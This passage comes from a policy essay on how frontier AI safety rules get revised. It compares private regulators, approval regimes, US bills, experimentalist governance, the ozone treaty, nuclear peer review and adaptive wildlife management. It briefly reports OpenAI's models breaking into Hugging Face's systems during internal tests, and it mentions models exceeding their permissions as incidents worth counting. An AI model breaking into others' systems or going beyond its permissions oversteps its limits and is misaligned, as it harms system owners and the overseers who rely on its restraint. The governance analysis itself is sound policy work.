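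The original text had no deadlines either. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the task force and the companies added some on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

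The signatories therefore tightened the accord within about nine weeks, far faster than a legislature could have tightened a law. But they could drop a deadline just as quickly, without a vote or a public explanation. The table compares this revision with the others.

| Revision | Speed | Public reasons | Consultation | Who can stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act on the compute threshold | Several months | Compulsory | Experts from the member states | Parliament, the Council or the EU's courts |
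| EU omnibus | About eight months | Given | Public legislative process | The EU's legislators |
| California's definitions | Yearly review, then a new law | Compulsory report | Academics, industry and others | The Legislature or the Governor |
| US order on Anthropic's models | Immediate | None a month later | None announced | The administration, or a court if someone sues in time |
| US testing framework | About two months | Text withheld | Not disclosed | The administration |
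| Accord deadlines | About nine weeks | None needed | The six companies | Any signatory, by not complying |

### Building capacity before using it

The federal government improvised partly because it lacked the people and procedures to do otherwise. Bailey doubts that it has the in-house expertise to judge frontier risks quickly enough. Better-prepared officials might have noticed in June that older models shared Fable's weakness.

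Charlie Bullock and Christoph Winter, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a strategy they call "radical optionality". Bullock (2026) argues that because nobody knows when or whether AI will transform society, governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well later. They should protect whistleblowers, require companies to report important information and hire experts who can interpret it. He says these measures would be useful in almost any future and would barely slow innovation. He also notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

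Bullock concedes that a libertarian might object to giving the government new powers and trusting it not to invent reasons to use them. He cannot promise that nobody will abuse them. One reader of his article added that, after a Supreme Court ruling on 29 June, the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. An expert agency under that kind of control could make an arbitrary order more effective.

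The strategy also doesn't specify when governments should stop preparing and start regulating, because Bullock reserves strict rules for "transformative" AI, if it arrives, without defining a test for its arrival. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its own threshold for AI research makes that omission more serious. Legislators would probably make the decision, and companies and the public could object as they would to any bill, but without an agreed test, legislators could keep postponing it.

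### Private regulators in competition

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private regulators do much of the work of revising the rules. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the required results and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers choose among these regulators, which compete to find cheaper or better methods. A regulator could update its tests within days, without a new law, and the government could revoke its licence if the results were poor.

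This suits a technology that changes faster than legislation, as Andrew Freedman argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, says that a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes will work, but that freezing a perfect set of rules will not.

But developers may choose whichever private regulator asks least of them. To prevent this, the government would have to judge the regulators' work, which would require much of the expertise it now lacks. Private regulators would also depend on very few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a related plan for private assessors, counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent. If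 one regulator served five developers that each paid the same amount, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income. If several regulators shared the market, each would depend even more on the customers it had.

Under such a scheme, the private regulator would revise the detailed rules and the government would revise the goals. A developer that disliked a change could move to another regulator, but the public could not, and might not learn of the change unless the licence required the regulator to publish it. States are already trying parts of this idea. California's SB 813 will recognise auditors, though hiring one will be voluntary, and in July Illinois became the first state to require a third-party audit of AI models, according to Bailey.

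### Permission first

Approval regulation shifts the burden of persuasion to the company. For example, a company cannot sell a new medicine until an agency has approved it based on tests the company had to run. If AI were regulated this way, a developer that wanted to cut its four-week safety test to one week would first have to convince the agency that one week was enough. No other proposal here gives an outsider such direct control over whether a developer can loosen its safety rules.

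Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the US Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a developer can change a model with further training or new tools, so a regulator would struggle to define what it had approved. The possible harms are also deeply uncertain, and many parties share responsibility for building and using a model. Carpenter and Ezell expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to help with some of these problems.

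An agency that approved only public releases would also have acted too late to stop OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face's systems, which happened during internal tests. Approval could cover training and internal use as well, but the agency would then have far more decisions to make. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a compulsory assessment binds developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The US Constitution may also limit such a scheme. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

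The agency would set and revise the tests. A developer denied approval could appeal or sue, and would have good reason to. People who thought an approval too lenient would find it harder to object, because much of the evidence would be confidential.

### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward versions of these ideas in three proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

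| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who evaluates models | Distinctive power or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

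FRONTIER is the most flexible, so it is the easiest to adapt as models change. But without binding federal standards, a verifier may have little to hold a company to beyond the company's own promises. MONITOR would turn Washington's improvised licensing into a formal system with the statutory basis that Just Security found missing. It would also have the problems of approval regulation.

SAFE goes furthest, because it would let the government's AI testing centre require developers to "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". That wording suggests that a company might propose its own limit. If so, it would matter a great deal whether the company could later raise the limit without the centre's consent. Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem is that most of the measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's trend held, time horizons would double five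 times in that period, becoming 32 times as long, and the standards would have to suit models far more capable than any their drafters had tested.

FRONTIER has already been through a large revision. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the much longer draft it came from, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The Foundation for American Innovation explained that this first version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the longer draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. Trahan's revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force, but Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor.

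The other two proposals also would not override stronger state laws, so a federal regulator that loosened its own rules could not cancel the duties a state imposes. Congress could amend any of the three once passed, but the Commerce Department would make most of the detailed changes. Companies can usually challenge those changes in court under ordinary US administrative law. A member of the public who thought a revision too weak would often struggle to prove the direct injury that federal courts require before hearing a case.

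SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, without the 18-month wait for its other provisions. The Secretary's department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June, and a clear statutory power would fix only part of what went wrong then. The law would also need to require the Secretary to publish reasons within a fixed time, and to make each order expire unless someone outside the department agreed to renew it.

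## How does experimentalist governance try to keep revision honest?

Experimentalist governance is a way of regulating problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Its defenders expect the rules to change, but they want people other than the rule-makers to examine each change and compare it with the alternatives. Rule-makers therefore have to justify every rule again, much as officials do with an emergency order that expires unless an outsider renews it.

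### Four steps, then round again

Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, described a pattern they had found across European Union policy, on subjects from electricity to the approval of medicines. It has four steps:

1. National governments and EU institutions agree on a broad goal, such as a unified energy grid, and on ways to measure progress.
2. National ministries and regulators pursue the goal as they see fit.
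3. In return for that freedom, they report their results regularly, and their peers compare them with the results of other methods.
4. The participants revise the goal, the measures and the procedure, and bring in newcomers whose views they have come to need.

The cycle then starts again. Sabel and Zeitlin think it can work only if policymakers recognise that they don't know how to achieve their goals, and if none of them is strong enough to impose a solution on the rest.

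Dorf and Sabel set out the idea in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (1998). They thought American life had become too complex and changeable for Congress to govern with precise rules. They wanted local bodies to choose their own methods and share what they learned. Federal agencies would then base national standards on the best practice so far, and could raise a standard whenever somebody found a better method.

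Suppose three AI developers agree that their models must not help a novice make a biological weapon. Each builds its own filter and reports how long skilled testers need to get round it, and the times are 40, 60 and 200 hours. The developer with the 40-hour filter has to explain the gap or close it, and the next common standard might be 150 hours. A rival's strong protections thus give a developer a reason to do more, whereas OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's marginal-risk clauses let those companies do less if a rival's protections are weak.

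### Explaining a choice to people who understand it

An ordinary overseer compares what someone did with what the rule required. Sabel and Zeitlin argue that this doesn't work when the overseer has only a vague idea of the right action. Someone who departs from the instructions may then find an approach the overseer would have preferred, in which case the rule should change to match.

Sabel and Zeitlin, drawing on a study of EU administration by Nicolaides and colleagues, propose a different test. Decision-makers should have to show how they considered the effects on others, explain their choices adequately, and face legal challenge and, preferably, regular peer review. Peers matter because they know enough to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Sabel and Zeitlin call this dynamic accountability.

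Peer review partly addresses the problem of a company rewriting the standard by which others judge it, because peers judge the rewriting too. When Anthropic doubled the interval between its tests, a peer that had run good tests every three months could have asked why Anthropic could not. California's law requires a company to give a reason for such a change, but it does not ensure that anyone has both the knowledge and the duty to question that reason.

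An organisation can also go through the four steps without learning anything. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Burca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) calls such cases "pseudo-experimentalist". In one, international lenders let poor countries write their own plans for reducing poverty and promised to revise the programme based on experience. But the lenders' officials were sure they already knew the solution, so the countries took part only as a formality. At the International Labour Organization, employers' associations and trade unions used their vetoes to block a similar reform.

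Anthropic's present policy has several features of experimentalist governance, including broad goals, freedom over methods, regular reports and frequent revision. However, it doesn't meet the standards of de Burca and co-authors, because Anthropic sets the goals itself and no group of peers compares its results with those of other developers.

### A fallback that everyone wants to avoid

Peers can ask awkward questions, but a company may give misleading figures or refuse to answer. Experimentalists rely on a penalty default to discourage this. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner developed the idea in 1989 for contract law, where courts need default rules for anything a contract leaves out. The usual default is the rule most people would have agreed on. Ayres and Gertner pointed out that a less popular rule can be better if it makes people reveal what they know.

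Suppose a factory owner will lose a million dollars a day if a carrier delivers a part late. If the law makes the carrier pay only for losses it could have foreseen, the owner has a reason to tell the carrier about the million-dollar loss before signing. The two sides can then agree on a price and a schedule that reflect the risk.

Sabel and Zeitlin apply the same reasoning to regulation. A court or agency threatens to impose a rule that all the parties fear unless they set up a trustworthy way to share information and act on it. The rule doesn't have to be good policy, because its purpose is to make cooperation more attractive. For example, the Florence forum, created by the EU in 1998, brought together electricity regulators, ministries, companies and consumer groups. When talks seemed likely to stall, the European Commission would warn that it might use competition law, which could leave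 the obstructive parties worse off than a compromise.

An AI regulator could require a developer that wants to loosen a safeguard to keep the old one in place until an outside panel accepts its reasons. The developer holds most of the evidence, and this rule would give it a reason to disclose that evidence, whereas under current American law it can usually gain more by saying little.

The fallback must also be something a government would be willing to impose. Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain problem applies here, because a threat to do something bad for everyone is hard to carry out when the time comes. An order halting the whole industry might therefore deter nobody. A threat to make a company keep one old safeguard for a few more weeks is easier to believe, because carrying it out would do the public little harm. Officials also have to announce in advance how a company can avoid the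 penalty. Washington did not explain its order against Anthropic, so other developers could not learn from it what to do differently.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightened its own limits

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from refrigerators and aerosol cans were destroying. Sabel and Victor, in *Fixing the Climate*, treat the protocol as one of the great successes of experimentalist problem-solving.

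The governments began with little agreement. In Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?*, Sabel and Victor recall that the parties agreed ozone loss had to stop and that they should start by halving the main CFCs by 1998. They did not agree on how great the risk was, whether industry could find substitutes in time, or whether half was the right amount. Even so, the original *Montreal Protocol* made the cut automatic unless a two-thirds majority decided otherwise, so governments that wanted to avoid it would have had to win a vote.

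Every four years, expert panels reassess the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the costs. Committees on particular uses, such as solvents and fire extinguishers, look for substitutes. As de Burca and co-authors explain, the committees drew their formal members from user industries and regulators to reduce the risk of capture. Chemical producers were not formal members but still took part in the investigations. On one site visit, committee experts saw a German machine that soldered circuit boards in a controlled atmosphere, which reduced the need to clean them with solvents. Companies bought the machine and exchanged reports on how to improve it.

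The parties can then use these assessments to adjust the limits. Under the current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), an adjustment works as follows:

- all parties receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it;
- the parties try to reach a consensus;
- if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others;
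- the decision binds every party, normally six months after official notice.

No country has to ratify the adjustment, and a country that voted against it is still bound. The procedure covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To add a new one, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it.

They used the procedure to tighten the limits on the main CFCs twice within six years.

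| Decision | Limit for industrial countries | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Half the 1986 level by 1998–99 | About 15 months |
| London, June 1990 | Zero by 2000 | About 8 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | A quarter of the 1986 level from 1994, zero from 1996 | About 10 months |

The London changes were in force by 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties. These changes were quick for a treaty, but each took more than a year, including the six months' notice. An AI version would need much shorter deadlines.

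The parties also loosened limits. When the search for a substitute failed, they could extend a deadline or allow an "essential" use. Asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the medicine, got extra time while the committee consulted doctors and manufacturers country by country. Once companies had invented safe alternatives, the committee warned the industry that a ban was coming. Exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide had a more troubled history. Countries had to request exemptions, and the committee had to explain any refusal and advise the country on how to comply. Anthropic, by contrast, needed only its own board's approval to withdraw its promise to pause.

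Trade measures penalized countries that stayed outside the treaty. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. A country outside the treaty could avoid the bans if the parties found that it was fully complying and it had supplied data showing this. A country that refuses to accept controls on a new chemical is treated as outside the treaty for that chemical. De Burca and co-authors add that the threat of unilateral American trade restrictions had brought hesitant governments to the negotiations. Rich countries also paid most of developing countries' compliance costs.

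By 2018 the ozone layer was healing, and the United Nations (2018) expected it to recover by about the middle of the century. It is less clear how far Montreal's lessons apply elsewhere. Battistoni, in *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, finds it worrying that Sabel and Victor rely on Montreal as their main example, and asks why its lessons have not helped the climate in three decades. Sabel and Victor answer that climate negotiators copied the treaty but not the committees that made it work. That may be part of the reason, but the ozone problem was also easier to solve. DuPont, the best-known producer, made most of its money from other chemicals and stood to profit from the substitutes.

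### Inspectors on loan

The American nuclear industry is a closer comparison to AI because its companies set up the reviews themselves. The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Dorf and Sabel, relying on Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, call it a "more nearly complete example" of experimentalist administration than most.

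INPO collects reports of safety problems from every plant, separates the dangerous from the harmless, and sends the industry an analysis of what went wrong. Its teams then check whether each plant has learned from these analyses. A team prepares for a week at headquarters and spends two weeks at the plant, watching the work for twelve hours a day and asking why people do things as they do. Up to six of the inspectors are on loan from other companies.

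INPO sends its findings to the chief executive and the board, so that middle managers cannot soften them on the way up. At a yearly meeting, it also shows all the chief executives how their plants rank. It cannot fine anyone, but it can suspend a company's membership, and the federal regulator receives its evaluations.

Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell by 80% between 1980 and 1990, and activations of safety systems fell by 60% between 1985 and 1990. Regulators and companies also made many other changes after the accident, so not all of the improvement was due to the reviews.

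The companies had strong reasons to take the reviews seriously. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them, which explains Rees's title. The industry's mutual insurer has also taken INPO's ratings into account when setting premiums.

Critics objected that INPO does not publish its reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the government did not have to release the reports INPO had voluntarily given it. Dorf and Sabel accept that confidentiality can encourage candour, and note that the reports reach regulators. But they think INPO is more secretive than it needs to be. They point to American chemical plants, which since the late 1980s have had to publish their estimated releases of toxic substances, often with good effect.

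For AI, peers could see the full evidence, while the public could see the rankings and what each company had promised to fix.

### Is this just hierarchy?

In both these cases, a powerful authority stood in the background. In *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?*, the political scientist Tanja Börzel (2012) asks how far the concept differs from existing ones. She objects that much of what looks like learning among equals rests on ordinary hierarchy. If regulators cooperate because the Commission might otherwise legislate or sue, the Commission's power explains much of their cooperation. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, also ask how far new forms of governance in general rely on hierarchy.

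Sabel and Zeitlin had answered an earlier version of this objection in 2007. They agreed that penalty defaults draw on official authority, but said they use it differently. In ordinary bargaining overseen by a government, officials could produce a nearly acceptable rule themselves, and the parties negotiate to get something a little better. In the Florence forum, the Commission had no such rule. It could disrupt the industry through competition law, but that law deals with individual cases after the event, so it could never have produced the detailed arrangements that a shared electricity market needed.

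This explains well where the rules came from, but it doesn't answer most of Börzel's point about power. Experts on loan from other companies may know better than any official how to improve a reactor, but someone must still be able to act if the owner ignores them. De Burca and co-authors offer a counterexample, the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, which developed without a comparable threat. Disability organisations helped write that treaty and closely monitor how governments apply it. But the people a biological attack might harm have no similar organisation inside an AI company.

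### What a sandbox can show

Some scholars also class regulatory sandboxes as experimentalist. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with some relief from the usual rules. Financial regulators used them first, and the EU's AI Act now provides for them. A company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith is exempt from fines under the Act, though it remains liable for any harm it causes to others.

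For example, a company with software that ranks job applicants can't be sure what the regulator will accept as proof of fairness, and the regulator has no evidence of how the software behaves. In a sandbox, they can test it together, find out which checks catch discrimination, and drop those that don't. The regulator can then use the results to write a better rule for everyone.

A frontier developer could learn something similar about procedures. It might compare two ways of reporting near misses, or give outside evaluators different levels of access and see which group finds more planted faults. It would learn much less about catastrophic risk, because a few months without an accident are weak evidence about rare events, and software can behave differently once millions of people use it. The test environment would also have to be secure, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

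A sandbox can also lack the peer comparison that experimentalism depends on. If one company works privately with one regulator, nobody else can ask why its results are worse than another company's. Regulators choose whom to admit, and governments compete to attract AI companies, so regulators may soften the conditions. Sandboxes need published results and a firm end date to inform a revision without becoming an exemption.

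### Would it work for frontier AI?

Frontier AI seems to meet Sabel and Zeitlin's two conditions. Nobody knows how to make the most capable models safe, and no single company or government can dictate the answer. In other ways, frontier AI fits experimentalist governance less well than ozone or nuclear power does.

| | Ozone treaty | Nuclear reviews | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is compared | Countries | More than 100 reactors | About five leading companies |
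| What peers can count | Chemicals made and traded | Emergency shutdowns | Incidents, if companies notice and report them |
| Effect of safety on business | New market for substitutes | Fewer costly shutdowns | Possible loss of ground to rivals |
| Fallback for those who refuse | Trade bans | Suspension, attention from the regulator | None agreed |

Comparing only five companies can show which is weakest, but it won't reveal a weakness they all share. If none of them could stop a determined employee from stealing a model's weights, each would look normal beside the others. Reviewers from outside the industry, such as government security specialists, would have to set some standards before any company meets them.

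Secrecy rules out INPO's method for some subjects. Given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's study, the company would hardly invite OpenAI's engineers to watch its researchers for two weeks. Rivals could more easily review each other's defences against jailbreaks or handling of incidents, where sharing a good method makes every company's models safer. Reviewers of research methods would have to be outside evaluators or government experts, and there are few of either.

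Racing gives companies a reason to hide good results as well as bad ones. A developer with an excellent but expensive safeguard gains little from reporting it unless the safeguard then becomes compulsory for its rivals too. A large market such as the EU could refuse models from any developer that stayed out of the reviews, serving the same purpose as the trade bans did for ozone. Some companies would still lose, including any asked to give up its lead. Green (2021) argues that experimentalism will achieve little on climate change until governments deal with the conflicts between winners and losers.

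AI also lacks good measures of safety. INPO could count emergency shutdowns, which are hard to hide and happen far more often than accidents. METR had no such count at Anthropic. Peers may do better to start by counting small failures, such as a model going beyond its permissions. But a company that monitors its models closely will find more of these than a careless one, so ranking companies by the count alone would penalize the more careful company. Reviewers would have to check how well each company monitors its models before comparing the counts.

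The possibility of irreversible harm is the most serious obstacle, because experimentalism relies partly on learning from mistakes. De Burca and co-authors suggest that it does not work for matters of "high politics", where governments decide directly and errors have very serious consequences. Their example is Cold War nuclear arms control, which relied on detailed treaties and monitoring. Frontier AI is moving towards high politics, now that the US government treats it partly as a national security issue.

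Dorf and Sabel describe an older compromise from Gifford Pinchot, who ran the US Forest Service in the early twentieth century and wanted rules for public land that officials could correct as they learned. He favoured short leases and adjustable fees, but he would have banned any use that did irreparable damage, such as overgrazing. An AI regulator could similarly let developers experiment with their filters and tests while prohibiting a few things outright, such as training a model that the developer cannot contain.

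## How well has adaptive environmental management worked?

Pinchot's idea of land rules that officials could correct as they learned became a formal method in the 1970s. IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, began work on the method in 1975 (*Adaptive Environmental Management*, 1978). The project's leader published the founding book, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, 1978). Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist at the University of British Columbia, developed the theory in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). Officials have since promised adaptive management for rivers, forests and fisheries in many countries, and researchers have checked how often they delivered it.

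### Predictions first, results second

Adaptive management treats each decision about a natural resource as a test. It works as a cycle:

1. Managers agree on a goal with the people affected, such as a large catch that can last.
2. Scientists write down rival models of how the resource behaves. Each model predicts what every available action would do.
3. The managers choose an action, giving most weight to the models they trust most.
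4. They monitor what happens.
5. They put more trust in the models that predicted well and less in the others.
6. They choose again, using the new weights.

Unlike adaptive management, trial and error doesn't involve written predictions. If officials cut a fishing quota and the stock grows, they may credit the cut, although the stock might have grown anyway. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, points out that nobody can both treat a river and leave it untreated. Measuring a treatment's effect therefore always requires a model of what would have happened without it.

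Adaptive management can be passive or active. A passive manager takes whatever action looks best today and learns from the result. An active manager will also take actions that look slightly worse in the short run in order to learn more. For example, a passive manager who doubts that a salmon stock can recover might keep the quota steady and watch the counts, while an active one might cut fishing sharply for several years to find out. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, warn against assuming that the active form is always better. It can cost more and harm part of the ecosystem, and it isn't worthwhile when more knowledge would hardly change the decision.

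### How a duck count sets the hunting season

The United States has used adaptive management to set its duck-hunting seasons since 1995. An invented example shows how the calculation works.

Suppose biologists disagree about whether hunting reduces a duck population. In one model, every duck hunters shoot is an extra death. In the other, hunting makes little difference, because the surviving ducks have more food and fewer die in winter. The biologists start with 50% confidence in each model. After the hunting season, they count 8 million ducks. The first model had predicted a 30% chance of a count near that size, and the second a 15% chance.

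The biologists update their confidence with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. They multiply each model's starting weight by the probability of the result under that model, which gives 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 for the first model and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for the second. They then divide each product by the total, 0.225, so the first model's new weight is 0.15 ÷ 0.225, or 67%, and the second's is 33%.

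The new weights can change the season. Each season in the table has a score that combines this year's hunting with its effect on hunting in later years.

| Season | Score if hunting adds deaths | Score if it makes little difference | Average at 50/50 | Average at 67/33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Moderate | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Liberal | 4 | 10 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

After the count, the moderate season replaces the liberal one as the option with the best average. Hunters may dislike the change, but they agreed to the models, the scores and the options before anyone knew the count.

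The real programme uses four models of the mallard, the most closely studied duck. The models differ on whether hunting adds to total deaths and on how much breeding slows when ducks are crowded. Each year the government compares the models' predictions with the observed population and updates the weight it gives each model. It then chooses a closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal hunting season.

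The weights have moved slowly. In the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005*, the models in which crowding has only a weak effect on breeding had 91% of the weight for mallards in the middle of the continent. The models in which hunting adds deaths had only 58%, which the agency called "equivocal". That figure rose to 60% in the agency's 2007 report and 62% in its *2008 AHM report*. Richardson, Mill and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of adaptive wildlife management*, credit the programme with identifying the best model on both questions. The agency's weights from those years support that claim for breeding but not for hunting.

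One likely reason is that the seasons have varied so little. If hunters get a liberal season every year, the government can't observe the effect of a much stricter one. *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, published by Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group popular with hunters, forecasts liberal seasons again in 2027–28 on all four of the country's main migration routes. The group's panellists blamed the recent fall in duck numbers on drought and lost habitat, not hunting. They may well be right, but it takes a long time to find out with a passive programme.

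### Easier to tighten than to loosen

The programme has worked better as a way of keeping promises. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), neither the agency nor the regional councils that advise it have recommended departing from the option selected using the method for the general duck season since 1995.

The agency has departed from the separate rules it has for some species. In 2002 and 2003, northern pintails fell to record lows and the breeding forecast was poor, so the agency set stricter limits than the pintail rule required. It revised that rule in 2004 to include what it had learned. It also tightened the limits for one population of Canada geese in 2022, after the pandemic interrupted the surveys.

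Officials who face an urgent biological problem can set stricter hunting limits than the method prescribes and explain them in a memorandum. If they want to allow more hunting than it prescribes, they have to start a formal rulemaking to change the method itself. A safety framework could work the same way, by letting a developer add a safeguard immediately but requiring notice, evidence and outside comment before it removes one.

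The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has also changed how it publishes the hunting seasons. It used to issue at least four rulemaking documents a year, and from 2018 to 2025 it published the last one an average of only seven days before hunting began. Under the 2026 rule, it will normally issue one memorandum every three years, with at least 30 days for comments, but will still count the birds and apply the method every year. In June the agency called this change "noncontroversial" and judged that it didn't need to take comments before adopting it, though it invited them afterwards. The final rule followed at the end of August.

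Less frequent rulemaking may do little harm if officials are only applying a fixed method. The same rule makes the options for general duck seasons harder to change, because it puts them into the regulations and limits how often the agency may revise them. But the agency can make "technical updates" to its methods through a public notice, without a rulemaking. Since 2020 these updates have included replacing the population models for mid-continent mallards and mourning doves. A new model can change the season even if the options stay the same, much as a developer can change its tests without changing its threshold.

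### A catch formula for tuna

The countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna found a different way to commit in advance. By about 2010, fishing had reduced the spawning stock to roughly 5% of its unfished size. The countries set a shared catch limit through the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna, which in 2011 adopted a formula for calculating it.

Before the members agreed to the formula, scientists tested several candidates on simulated tuna stocks. In some simulations few young fish survived, and in others past catches had been larger than the records showed. The scientists looked for a formula that performed acceptably across this range, even if another did better in one case. The members wanted a 70% chance of rebuilding the stock to 20% of its unfished size by 2035.

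The formula sets a limit for three years at a time, using data such as the number of fish caught for a given amount of fishing and the number of young fish scientists find. It cannot change the limit by more than 3,000 tonnes at once, which gives fishing companies some stability. Scientists have already tested the formula against rival models, so, unlike the duck programme, it doesn't update weights on those models and only has to respond to new data.

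No simulation covers everything, so the commission also agreed on a procedure for exceptional circumstances. Each year the scientists check for anything outside the range they tested, such as a very low count of young fish, a missing survey or a large unreported catch. If they find something, they judge how serious it is and may advise the commission to depart from the formula. This escape clause requires scientists to show that the evidence falls outside the tested range, so a member country can't invoke it simply because the new limit is inconvenient.

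The stock has recovered faster than planned. The commission's scientists put it at about 20% of its unfished size in 2020, a level it was meant to reach some fifteen years later, and at about 23% in 2023. Meanwhile, the catch limit more than doubled, from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 20,647 tonnes for 2024 to 2026.

The formula deserves only part of the credit. The members had already cut the limit by about a fifth in 2009, and better catch records made it harder to fish illegally. The formula has also been politically easy to follow, because every limit it has produced since 2011 has been at least as high as the one before. We don't know whether the members would accept a deep cut if the formula produced one, and ministers in many other fisheries have set limits above scientific advice.

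The formula depends heavily on honest data. The commission chose an earlier one in 2005 but shelved it after a 2006 review of fish markets indicated large unreported catches over many years. Its scientists have since relied more on evidence that fishing fleets don't produce. The 2019 formula, which aims for 30% of the unfished stock, uses genetic tagging. Scientists take tissue from young fish, release them and look for matches in later catches to estimate how many young fish there are. AI developers supply most of the evidence about their own models, so a formula for safeguards would have the same weakness as the one the commission shelved.

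### Many plans, few experiments

The duck and tuna cases are exceptions. In the twenty years to 1997, Walters took part in 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Only seven led to relatively large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and repetition. In two others, the planners could find no practical experiment to run. The remaining 16 disappeared without a visible result or got stuck in modelling.

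Ten years later the results were similar. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, on problems from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. Most had failed in the sense that nobody carried out an experimental plan, and the few that went ahead had serious trouble with monitoring.

Westgate and colleagues searched the scientific literature instead of drawing on their own cases. They found 1,336 relevant articles on adaptive management, but only 61 claimed to have done it, and these described 54 projects. The articles gave quantitative results for only 27 projects and compared those results with an underlying model for only 13. (The review's abstract describes the 13 as the projects with published monitoring data, but the full text gives the stricter test.) Seven of the 13 lasted eight years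 or less. The longest, the American waterfowl programme, lasted 25 years.

Richardson and colleagues later looked only at the management of vertebrates, with a longer list of requirements.

| Review | Attempts examined | How many met the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Walters (1997) | 25 planning exercises | 7 became large experiments, 2 of them well designed |
| Westgate and colleagues | 54 projects | 13 compared results with a model |
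| Richardson and colleagues | 56 studies | 10 included all seven recommended elements |

These counts probably miss some good work. Westgate and colleagues found no fishery project that claimed to practise adaptive management, but thought there were probably some useful fisheries studies in books and technical reports outside their search. A search like theirs can miss work such as the tuna formula. Even so, three reviews with different methods found that the full cycle is rare.

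Most projects did the easier parts of adaptive management. Of the studies that Richardson and colleagues examined, 94% had a clear programme of regular monitoring and 90% had specific objectives. But only 44% forecast the results and estimated the uncertainty, and only 25% used the monitoring data to improve their forecasts. Many managers therefore collected evidence without first saying what would change their minds. Frontier developers could do the same by publishing regular reports without ever stating which result would show that a safeguard had failed.

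Success was more common where managers adapted. In 16 studies with defined objectives, managers changed course in response to monitoring. Half of these met their objectives and a quarter partly met them. The sample is small, and people may be less likely to publish failures, so this is modest support for the method.

### Why officials prefer to wait

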